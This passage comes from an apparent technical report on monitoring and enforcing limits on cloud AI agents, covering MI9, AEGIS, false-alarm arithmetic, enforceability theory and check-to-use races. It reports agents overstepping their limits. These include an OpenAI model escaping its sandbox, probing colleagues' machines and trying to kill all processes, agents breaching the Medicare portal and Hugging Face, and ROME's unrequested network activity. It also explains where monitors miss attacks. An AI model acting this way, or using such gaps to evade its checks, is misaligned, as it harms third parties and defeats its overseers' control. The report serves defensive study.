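Next, the software compares the activity with the expected behaviour for that agent and task, and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough. A person or a program then responds by watching the agent more closely, restricting it or stopping it.

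The expectations can come from a statistical baseline of how the agent usually behaves, so nobody has to write down what is allowed. But unusual behaviour is often harmless, and an agent handling a rare outage will behave unusually just when its operator needs it most. A baseline also treats bad behaviour as normal if the agent has usually behaved that way.

The operator can instead derive expectations from the task. An agent that analyses one project's data should open that project's files and no others. This works from the first day, but a poor description of the task produces poor expectations, just as poor descriptions led Noyan's classifier to choose poor permissions.

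A second language model can also read the trace and judge whether the actions fit the task. It can recognise a strange sequence that no baseline or list describes, but it can also misjudge an ordinary one or be misled by text in the trace.

### MI9's drift detection

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for overseeing agents, developed at the bank Barclays, that includes a refined statistical baseline. The framework keeps a separate baseline for each goal, because the same agent behaves differently when investigating an alert than when clearing out old volumes. Each baseline records how often the agent uses each tool and in what order. MI9 compares recent activity with the baseline and treats a change in behaviour under an unchanged goal as drift.

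To measure the change, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* gives the share of each kind of action in the baseline, *Q* gives the shares in recent activity, and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no kind of action in common. Here is an invented agent whose baseline for investigating alerts is 70% reading metrics, 25% reading logs and 5% restarting services:

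| Recent activity | Divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|
| 65% metrics, 30% logs, 5% restarts | 0.0023 |
| 40% metrics, 20% logs, 5% restarts, 35% reading configuration files | 0.21 |
| 69.5% metrics, 25% logs, 5% restarts, 0.5% deleting volumes | 0.0025 |

The measure flags the agent that has started reading configuration files in bulk. It barely changes for the last agent, which deleted one volume in 200 actions and scores about the same as an agent that read a few more logs than usual. This kind of baseline works well for detecting gradual or sustained changes, but it is a poor defence against a single disastrous call unless the operator also sets an alarm for any first use of a dangerous tool.

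An agent could escape its baseline by announcing a new goal, so MI9 accepts the change only if it fits the agent's behaviour and outside evidence. New goals also have no history, so MI9 uses baselines from similar goals where it can and otherwise starts with cautious thresholds. This lack of history may be a serious weakness in incident response, where the most important faults are often new to the agent.

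The evidence for MI9 is thin. Wang, Singhal and colleagues evaluated the whole framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and scored the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, while two combinations of existing tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. However, MI9 blocked only 58% of attempts. The researchers did not test drift detection separately, so its contribution is unknown.

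They also report a very low false-positive rate, which they define as the share of alarms that were false. That share depends heavily on how common attacks are. About 65% of their scenarios contained an attack, so even a detector that always raised an alarm would have been wrong only about 35% of the time. In normal operations, nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

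### AEGIS

The AEGIS system uses a description of the agent's task rather than its history. Li, Niu and colleagues built it for research computing clusters, which are groups of powerful machines that many scientists share (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). A scheduler called Slurm assigns the scientists' jobs to the machines. The researchers worried that an agent running with a scientist's full permissions might obey instructions an attacker had planted in shared data. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, so the agent could then send confidential results out through that connection.

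Each agent gets a profile of expected behaviour, which lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, the amount of data it may send and the agents it may share data with. An operator can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the Slurm job ID so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile.

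AEGIS places probes in each machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. They record when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. Ordinary programs can't do these things without the kernel, so the probes work without the agent's cooperation. Once a second, AEGIS signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the records with the profile and grades any violation.

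AEGIS responds to violations through Slurm. For a minor violation, it slows the agent down by limiting its processor time and memory. For a moderate one, it withdraws access to shared files, and for a severe one, it suspends the job. For a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

AEGIS applies explicit limits, so it has much in common with runtime enforcement. But it examines what an agent has already done, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prevent the first harmful step.

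They tested the working system on a single 256-core machine of the kind such clusters use, with four attacks and three trials of each. AEGIS detected the attack every time:

| Attack | What AEGIS noticed | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in shared data | Forbidden files, unapproved address | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left by another user's job on the same machine | Unapproved address | 50 bytes |
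| A compromised tool | Sensitive files, data leaving | 519 bytes |
| Two agents working together | Forbidden files, one agent reading what another had written | 503 bytes |

The median time to detection was about half a second for each attack, mostly because the researchers started each attack midway between two reports. An attack that began just after a report would go unnoticed for almost a second. The tiny amounts of data that got out also reflect the choice of test attacks. An agent sending at a gigabit per second could get more than 60 megabytes out in half a second.

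The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's capacity. Checking ten times a second cut the median detection time to 50 milliseconds but raised the verifier's usage to 0.439%, while checking every ten seconds gave a median of five seconds. The probes added more overhead, increasing the running time by 24.0% in tests that only opened files and 28.3% in tests that only read them, though normal programs spend much less of their time on such calls. Li and colleagues simulated larger workloads and estimated a total overhead of 1.10% for ten agents and 4.01% for 500.

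### Why AEGIS compares agents

In the last attack, one agent puts sensitive data in a shared folder and another picks it up and sends it out. Each agent's activity can look reasonable on its own. The AEGIS verifier therefore records what all the agents on the cluster read and write, and raises an alarm if one agent reads a file soon after another wrote it.

Li and colleagues replayed scripted attacks to test the value of this comparison. Without it, AEGIS missed the joint attack. They also built simple versions of four other defences. Monitoring network traffic for leaks, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent separately caught none. Because the researchers built these versions themselves, the results are better evidence of what each approach tends to overlook than of how commercial products would perform.

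In the same scripted tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with an optional layer that searches for known patterns of planted instructions. That layer is off by default, and without it AEGIS detected three attacks out of four.

Cooperating agents share files all the time, so the comparison could produce many false alarms. The researchers ran six harmless workflows, including a collaboration between two agents, and AEGIS raised no alarms over 42 actions. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how it would perform in a busy system. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would still raise no alarms over 42 of them about two times in three.

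In cloud operations, AEGIS would also need the control plane's records, because kernel probes can't read the encrypted calls an agent sends to the provider. Li and colleagues think their idea would work for agents in the cloud, but have not tested it there.

### Why most alarms may be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds good, but harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. The detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

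true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

Although the detector is right about 99% of all actions, more than 99% of its alarms are false. Checking all the alarms takes about 34 hours at two minutes each. If the agents take 2,000 actions a day, that work is spread over 50 days, with about 20 alarms, or 40 minutes of checking, a day. One engineer has time for that, but she might miss the true alarms, which would come about once every five days. Anthropic's paid testers had mostly stopped noticing dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a single session.

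Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the result, as the same invented numbers show:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Examines only the 5,000 actions that change something | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

The last row is correct only if all ten harmful actions are among the 5,000. That is not a safe assumption for an agent that could do harm just by reading, like the one in the password-reset logs.

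### Making the alarms useful

Defenders of behavioural detection reply that operators can treat some actions differently from others and need not treat every alarm as an emergency. A detector can also use more context, such as whether an engineer has scheduled a migration, before it flags a burst of deletions. MI9's separate baselines and AEGIS's task profiles serve the same purpose. It is unknown how much they reduce false alarms on a live cloud.

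An operator can also group alarms by session. Suppose the 100,000 actions came from 1,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and two of these sessions contained five harmful actions each. An engineer who reviews only sessions with at least three alarms will almost certainly see both harmful sessions, along with about 79 harmless ones. She has about 81 sessions to check instead of about 1,000 alarms, and the sequence of events in a session is easier to judge than a single action.

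That calculation treats false alarms as independent. In practice, one unfamiliar but legitimate job may set off dozens, so harmless sessions would reach the threshold more often than calculated. Grouping alarms also doesn't help when a single call causes the harm. An operator who waited for three alarms before acting could have missed the PocketOS deletion.

Finally, the response can match the strength of the evidence. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is true. Stopping the agent is worthwhile on average if

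*q* × (harm prevented) > (1 − *q*) × (cost of stopping it needlessly)

With *q* at 0.94%, stopping the agent is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is at least about 105 times the harm a needless stop would cause. A short pause before a deletion could easily meet that threshold. Ending a repair halfway might not, because the agent could already have taken the old servers out of use before starting the new ones.

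This is why MI9 has milder responses than shutting the agent down. It can monitor the agent more closely and refer risky decisions to a person, or let the agent finish its current task but not plan another. It can replace tools that make changes with read-only versions. It can also move the agent into an isolated environment where its calls return realistic answers but have no effect. Mild responses make false alarms less disruptive, but they leave a harmful agent more room to act.

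### ROME and the firewall alerts

One early success came from security software not designed for agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that trained the ROME model, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, although the training curves had shown no sign of trouble. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

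The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. After the violations recurred across several runs, they compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity and found that the traffic coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. None of this was requested in its tasks or required to complete them. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address.

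The firewall's records were valuable because they came from outside the agent's software. But the alerts identified servers, and people had to work out that an agent was responsible. *Let It Flow* doesn't report when the incident happened or how long this took. The firewall also recognised activity that security teams already look for, so its success is weaker evidence that a detector would notice an agent misusing normal access in a new way.

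### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI added behavioural monitoring after a model built to work alone for long periods did things that its safety tests had not revealed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case where the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but a benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post them there, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused the model's internal use.

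Its new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. An hour of repeated attempts should give such a monitor plenty of evidence, even if each attempt looks innocent. However, capable models may learn to evade monitors.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, which makes the results harder to interpret.

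Some behaviour classed as "low severity" would worry anyone running a cloud. In one example, the model noticed that a resource was missing and began exploring other live machines without a good reason. It also tried but failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. In another example, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill, but the command timed out before taking effect.

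OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It said the first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI evidently considered the monitor useful enough to resume work with the model, but the evidence covers only a few weeks of limited use and comes from the company that built both the model and the monitor.

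### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's monitor was for internal deployment. In June, during training and evaluation, another of the company's agents got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

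| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |

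OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for how the company responded. OpenAI found the access while reviewing old activity after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). No alarm had alerted it. OpenAI was apparently slow to notice the Hugging Face intrusion too. People familiar with the investigation said it took a week, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

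The Australian government's systems did not detect the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI evidently had the records, since it could reconstruct the event weeks later, but it did not compare them promptly with what the agent was supposed to be doing. Doing so is difficult at this scale. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and a detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs.

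It can also be hard to tell which activity deserves an alarm. OpenAI's review identified three other Australian sites its agents had used. At one, the material they downloaded appears to have been public. At another, an agent used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. The review's findings also changed. OpenAI's email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials on the Medicare portal, but according to IT-Online, OpenAI later said the model had retrieved credentials.

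In this case, the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency before it turned to the Medicare portal. Monitoring that flagged those attempts and paused the agent could have prevented the breach.

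## What each method can guarantee in theory

A static check can cover every possible run of a program, and a monitor can handle plans that nobody wrote in advance. Computer scientists have studied since 2000 which policies each method can enforce. They have found that a monitor can enforce practically everything static analysis can, and more, if both methods can examine the same program. That condition rarely holds for agents in the cloud, and there are some policies that no monitor can enforce.

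### Policies and safety properties

In this theory, a policy separates acceptable programs from unacceptable ones according to the traces they could produce. Traces can be endless, because nobody expects a cloud service to finish. A cloud operator might want these four policies:

1. Never delete a production volume.
2. Never delete a volume without a recent backup.
3. Eventually revoke every temporary administrator grant, meaning full control that somebody receives for one job.
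4. Let no customer's data influence what another customer sees.

A policy is a property if it judges each trace separately, without comparing it with others. A safety property is a property whose every violation is visible in a finite part of the trace, after which nothing can put it right. If *P* is the set of acceptable traces, this means

if a trace σ is not in *P*, then σ has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in *P*

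The ban on deleting production volumes is a safety property, because a deletion violates it whatever happens next. The policy on administrator grants is not a safety property, because a grant still in force after a month could still be revoked later, so no finite trace proves a violation.

### A monitor that can only stop the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that observes each step just before it happens and can halt the program. The monitor has no information about what the program would do later or might have done instead. Schneider argues that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

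The monitor observes one trace, so the policy has to be a property. The monitor also cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. If it rejects a trace, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

An operator can run a separate monitor of this kind for each rule, and together they enforce all the rules. Making a rule stricter never breaks a safety property, but it may forbid harmless work. At the extreme, a monitor that blocks everything satisfies the first two policies.

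A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce some safety properties, so the converse of Schneider's result is false. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The monitor can detect a violation once the ten seconds have passed, but it cannot prevent one, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit were ten program steps instead, the monitor could halt the program before it exceeded the limit.

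### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compared static analysis and monitoring with program rewriting, which alters a program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy. They defined the policies that each method can enforce as follows:

| Method | Exact condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
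| Static analysis | An algorithm decides in finite time, for every program, whether it satisfies the policy. Such policies are "recursively decidable". | The program finishes within 100 steps |
| Rewriting | An algorithm turns every program into one that satisfies the policy, and turns a program that already did into an equivalent one. | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
| Monitoring | The policy meets the condition for rewriting, and an algorithm exists that rejects every violating program in finite time but runs forever on the others. Policies with such an algorithm are "co-recursively enumerable". | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer |

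Monitoring has the advantage over static analysis because of the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, and predicting whether a program will ever take a forbidden action is just as hard. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, since it can wait until the program is about to take the action. A static analysis can reject every program it cannot prove safe, but then it also rejects some safe ones, as Soteria does with plans that contain loops.

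A monitor can also enforce any policy that static analysis can decide, by running the same analysis at the program's first step. The one exception is a policy that rejects all programs, which no monitor or rewriter can satisfy.

Hamlen and colleagues showed that co-recursive enumerability is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, not the exact limit earlier researchers had taken it to be, because a monitor may detect a violation too late. For example, suppose a program must never use a resource again after it signals that it has finished with it. A monitor can detect a violation only when the program returns to the resource, and by then another program may be using it.

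They also warn against always preferring monitoring, because a monitor may find a violation only partway through the work, and somebody then has to undo what was done. Their ranking assumes that the monitor can read the program. If the two methods have different information, each may enforce policies that the other cannot.

That is the usual situation with cloud agents. A control plane receives an agent's requests but has no access to the model that produced them, while a static check may have a role or a plan to examine but no requests yet. So in both theory and practice, neither method covers everything the other does.

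Static checks and runtime monitoring can also support each other. Hamlen and colleagues count ordinary access control as monitoring, because the system tests each request before carrying it out. A solver that analyses a role's permissions is therefore checking a monitor's rules. It doesn't have to predict what the agent will do, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The proof that a role cannot delete vol-7 is useful only because the control plane will refuse the request. Without the proof, engineers might discover a gap in the rules only after an agent had used it.

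### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor may be able to do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had been carried out, then release them once the whole series is acceptable. Databases treat transactions in a similar way.

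With this technique, a monitor can enforce any "infinite renewal" property, provided that a computer can check finite traces against it and that doing nothing is acceptable. Under such a property, an endless trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are acceptable. These properties include every safety property and some others, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record.

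The technique fails if the program needs an action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Operations agents constantly run into this problem. For example, an agent that rolls back the payment service has to find out whether the queues drain, and they won't drain after a pretend rollback.

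*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents whose calls are irreversible. Its monitor is a gate that must decide before each call, without blocking any run that complies with the policy. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one call with another. For example, a policy might require every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. The gate can't, because it cannot undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm. Schneider's limits therefore apply again to agent monitors when actions are irreversible.

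### Actions a monitor can only observe

A monitor can observe many things it cannot prevent, such as the clock advancing in Schneider's example. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues divided actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only observe. They proved that a monitor that can halt the system can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold: every violation results from a controllable action, a computer can check whether a finite trace could still turn out acceptable, and the empty trace is acceptable.

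A monitor can enforce some safety properties but not others. For example, it can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure, because it can refuse the logins. A rule that requires the system to deliver something within three units of a request is also a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because the rule is broken by time passing, which the monitor can't prevent.

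A program that reads a cloud audit log can only observe requests, because the log records them after the control plane has carried them out. The program can report that an agent deleted vol-7, but it cannot prevent the deletion. It follows from the theorem of Basin and colleagues that a program that cannot prevent any of a system's actions can enforce only policies that the system could never break anyway.

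A log can still help to prevent later harm. For example, a rule might forbid an agent that deletes a production volume from making any changes more than a minute after the deletion. This rule is enforceable if the log entry always arrives early enough for the program that reads it to withdraw the agent's credentials before the minute ends. Behavioural detectors that pause or restrict an agent after an alarm work on the same principle.

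A monitor's power to block actions is separate from its power to cause them. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block, add, both, or only observe. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024), the monitor has a clock and can initiate actions, for example by ordering the system to erase somebody's data. This ability matters for policies with deadlines.

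### Never delete a production volume

A monitor at the control plane can enforce this policy by refusing any request that would break it. The monitor needs a reliable record of which volumes are in production and a complete definition of deletion. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to do the same thing, some of them obscure. For instance, if deleting a project also deletes its volumes, the rule has to cover that request too.

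Static analysis can't determine whether an arbitrary agent program will ever delete a production volume, but it can prove that a role lacks permission to do so. That is enough if the agent has no other credentials. A time limit on the ban doesn't cause problems for either method. If the ban lasts only until Monday, the control plane can refuse deletions until then, and the rule can only loosen as time passes.

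### Never delete without a recent backup

This is also a safety property. A monitor can enforce it with a rule like the one-hour limit for vol-12 if it has accurate backup records and a trustworthy clock. A backup's ageing doesn't break the rule by itself, so the monitor only has to refuse deletions once the backup is too old.

A static check of the agent's plan could prove that a backup comes before every deletion. It usually can't prove that less than an hour will pass between the two, because nobody knows in advance how long the steps will take. Analysing the role's permissions would help only if the control plane could allow or deny a deletion based on the backup's age.

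The rule "back up every volume every hour" looks similar but is much harder to enforce. The agent can break it by doing nothing, so the monitor has to be able to start backups itself. Even then, the monitor can't guarantee that a backup from a failing disk will finish in time.

### Eventually revoke every temporary administrator grant

A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this policy, and halting could make matters worse by stopping the agent before it revokes the grant. An edit automaton also has trouble. Ligatti and colleagues consider a rule of the same form, that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, each can close in turn while another is always open. Similarly, if engineers always issue a new grant before revoking the last, each grant ends eventually, but there may never be a moment when none is in force. A monitor that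 waited for such a moment would wait forever. It also couldn't simulate issuing a grant, because the agent needs the real permissions to do its job.

A static check can prove that every path through a finite plan ends by revoking the grant. This guarantee depends on the agent following the plan and not crashing halfway.

Adding a deadline, such as one hour, turns the policy into a safety property, because a violation can be detected once the hour is up. A monitor that can only refuse requests still can't enforce it. The monitor described by Hublet and colleagues could enforce it if the control plane always carried out the monitor's command to revoke the grant before the deadline.

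Engineers can also change the rule to "nobody may use the grant after an hour". The control plane can then enforce it by refusing late requests, as it refuses expired access tokens. The new rule is stricter than the original policy, which sets no time limit, and would interrupt a legitimate repair that took 70 minutes.

### Let no customer's data influence what another sees

Suppose a customer's screen shows an estimated wait of five minutes. The trace of that run alone can't show whether another customer's data affected the estimate. Somebody would have to compare the estimate with what the screen would have shown if the other customer's data had been different. A policy that forbids one customer's data from affecting what another sees is therefore not a property, so a monitor cannot enforce exactly that policy.

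A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding a process that has read one customer's data from sending anything to another customer, but this also blocks harmless messages. Static analysis can track how data moves through ordinary programs, and some programming languages include such checks. With an agent, the analysis would probably have to assume that everything the model has read may influence everything it writes.

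Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it can't. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a file whose existence administrators want to keep secret. A rewriter can change each program so that the file never appears in its directory listings. A program that would have ignored the file works as before, and nobody has to determine whether the original program would have leaked the secret.

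A cloud operator can get a similar effect by limiting access, so that each customer's agent has its own memory and credentials and cannot reach anyone else's data. The operator still has to decide which kinds of influence count. On a shared machine, one customer's heavy use may slow another's service, which a strict reading of the policy would forbid. Limiting the ban on influence to a single day would not make it easier to monitor, because checking it would still mean comparing that day with versions of it that never happened.

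### What the theorems leave out

These guarantees assume that the monitor observes every relevant action, but some actions bypassed every real control that Toyoda and colleagues tested. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish this problem from a lack of computing power. No enforcement method, however sophisticated, can work if it relies on events it cannot observe.

The theorems also assume that the monitor can apply the policy's terms correctly. A computer can test whether a volume is called vol-7, but a rule against emailing personal information needs a judge that recognises such information. If the judge is a language model, it will make mistakes. Ray tested 23 model-based judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When he calibrated them to miss no more than 5% of the attacks, all 23 blocked everything. With a 10% limit, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the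 harmless instructions. The judges saw the instructions without any context, so a judge that also knew the context might do better.

Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a judge that could block its calls. The judge stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was present. Recorded runs of an unguarded agent therefore can't show how well a monitor will work.

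An even larger assumption is that somebody has written the correct policy. An agent can obey all four policies and still delete an old staging volume that its user wanted to keep. A monitor often can't check whether an action is what the user wanted, because that isn't written down. Dantas and colleagues describe a gap between making each action safe and making the whole task safe, and conclude that no current system closes it reliably at scale.

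Engineers can narrow the gap by testing the policy. The policy used to test the monitoring system in *Tether* (2026) has 24 rules and many exceptions, so mistakes are easy to make. Tether lets users describe a bad outcome and ask whether an agent could reach it without breaking the rules. A language model then tries to prove that this is impossible or to find a sequence of permitted actions that leads to it. Describing a bad outcome can be much simpler than writing the rules, but users still have to think of the outcome first.

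The rule language affects which tests are possible. Ray proves that, in some expressive languages, no algorithm can always determine whether a rule will ever block anything. He also describes a more limited language where an algorithm can always determine this. That language can still express spending caps and bans on using revoked access. Operators who need to check their policies therefore have good reason to accept a more limited language.

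A program can't determine whether a rule means what its author intended. Hublet and colleagues translate parts of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, into enforceable rules, and they want a legal expert and a technical expert to write those rules together. Even in a trial without legal experts, they found several inaccuracies in an earlier translation, which contained more than 900 formulas. For a cloud policy, the two experts might be a security engineer and the person who runs the database.

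Users can also state more of what they want before the agent starts. If PocketOS's founder had confirmed that the task was confined to staging and required no deletions, a monitor could have enforced those two limits as safety properties. Operators could also record each action that the rules allowed but a person rejected, and check whether a new rule could have caught it. Some rejections will depend on facts or preferences that nobody could have written down in advance, so a person will still have to make those decisions.

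## Whether a check still holds when the action takes effect

The theory of enforcement mostly treats a check and the action it allows as one step. In a live cloud, time passes between the two, and other engineers, agents and automatic systems keep changing the cloud. Engineers who rely on reviewed plans and approvals assume that nothing important will change in the meantime. Others trust only a check that the system makes as part of the change.

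This gap contributed to a major AWS outage on 20 October 2025, though no AI agent was involved. Programs called DNS Enactors update the network addresses where customers reach Amazon's services. According to AWS, an Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One Enactor passed this check and then met unusually long delays. Meanwhile, another applied a newer plan and deleted the old ones. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that this clean-up removed the outdated plan the slow Enactor was still applying, along with every address for the regional DynamoDB service, a database many other services depend on. InfoQ (2025) reported that AWS promised to fix the race condition before turning the automation back on.

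PocketOS's deletion was a different failure. Its volume was in production all along, and the agent never checked.

### How each safeguard goes out of date

Security engineers call the delay between a check and the action that relies on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Agents can make it longer, because they may read a record, reason about it, call other tools and wait for a person before they act. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposed merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts, so that the model doesn't run between the two steps. Together with the paper's other defences, this cut the share of agent runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). That survey found only one other paper devoted to the problem.

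A static check of a plan can be out of date by the time the plan is applied, because the plan describes changes to the cloud as it was when the plan was made. The forum answer *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes how Terraform guards against this. Each saved plan carries the serial number of the snapshot it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if a newer snapshot exists. *RIVA* (2026) lists emergency fixes made by hand and automatic scaling as causes of drift, where the real cloud no longer matches its description. But such changes don't create a new Terraform snapshot by themselves, so an outdated plan can still have the latest serial number.

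A proof about a role's permissions stays valid longer. For example, the proof that ops-agent cannot delete vol-7 holds until somebody edits the policies, even if the volume's tags change.

Permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) presents a prototype that compares the live state of the cloud with the state at approval, and only then creates a temporary credential for the change. The prototype's AWS credentials last at least 900 seconds, and its information about withdrawn approvals can be five seconds old. The cloud can still change between the comparison and the call, so the comparison considerably shortens the gap between approval and action but doesn't close it, although the paper claims it does.

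A person's approval can also go out of date. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents, run approved calls without rechecking whether the approval still holds. Zabolotnii proposes that an approval should lapse if anything the reviewer saw changes before the action, and that the system should test its mandatory conditions again after the reviewer signs off.

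Runtime checks leave the shortest gap between check and action, but two checks running at once can approve actions that together exceed a limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit. Each request is checked against the 9 credits already spent, so both are allowed, and the team's spending reaches 11. The agents draw on different accounts, so checking the accounts for conflicts would not reveal the problem. In a larger test, 256 requests competed for a budget that had room for 50. When the software looked up the budget first and then passed the figure to a policy engine, about 81 requests went through.

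### One version number, two different changes

Re-checking at the last moment raises the question of what to re-check. Zheng and colleagues built a test system, ShiftGuard, to compare the options.

In the paper's main example, an agent tries to promote a data snapshot, which means marking it as the one to use. The snapshot's record shows that validation passed, that nobody has promoted it yet and that policy allows promotion. The record is at version 17, and the version number goes up with every change.

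While the agent is deciding, the record might move to version 18 because an audit program updated a field, which leaves promotion safe, or because a new validation failed, which makes it unsafe. The version number alone doesn't show which of these happened.

ShiftGuard compares three guards. An any-change guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed since the agent's read. A version guard blocks it if this record's version has changed. A condition guard ignores versions and tests the safety condition again as part of the write:

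```
set promoted = true
where validation = passed and promoted = false
  and policy = allowed and integrity = ok
```

The database tests the condition and makes the change in one operation. The guards respond as follows:

| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Block |
| Audit update, version becomes 18 | Block | Block | Allow |
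| Note added to a separate monitoring table, version stays 17 | Block | Allow | Allow |

### What the tests found

Zheng and colleagues defined sixteen operations of this kind, including restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting a role. Three small open models proposed 3,456 actions. The researchers saved these and replayed each one under every guard, first in a simulator and then on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Any difference in the results therefore came from the guards, not the models.

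They also ran scripted proposals on PostgreSQL, in which the agent always chose the right action. A second program then made its change at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write:

| Method | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe writes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 0% | 45.5% |
| Any-change guard | 100% | 0% |
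| Version guard | 80% | 0% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

A separate check did not help here, because every change arrived just after it. With random timing, a separate check immediately before the write allowed unsafe writes on at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66.0% without any check. Most of the benefit therefore comes from checking late, and building the check into the write removes the small remaining risk. That risk matters more if an attacker can choose when to make a change, or if a normally fast step occasionally takes much longer, as it did at AWS.

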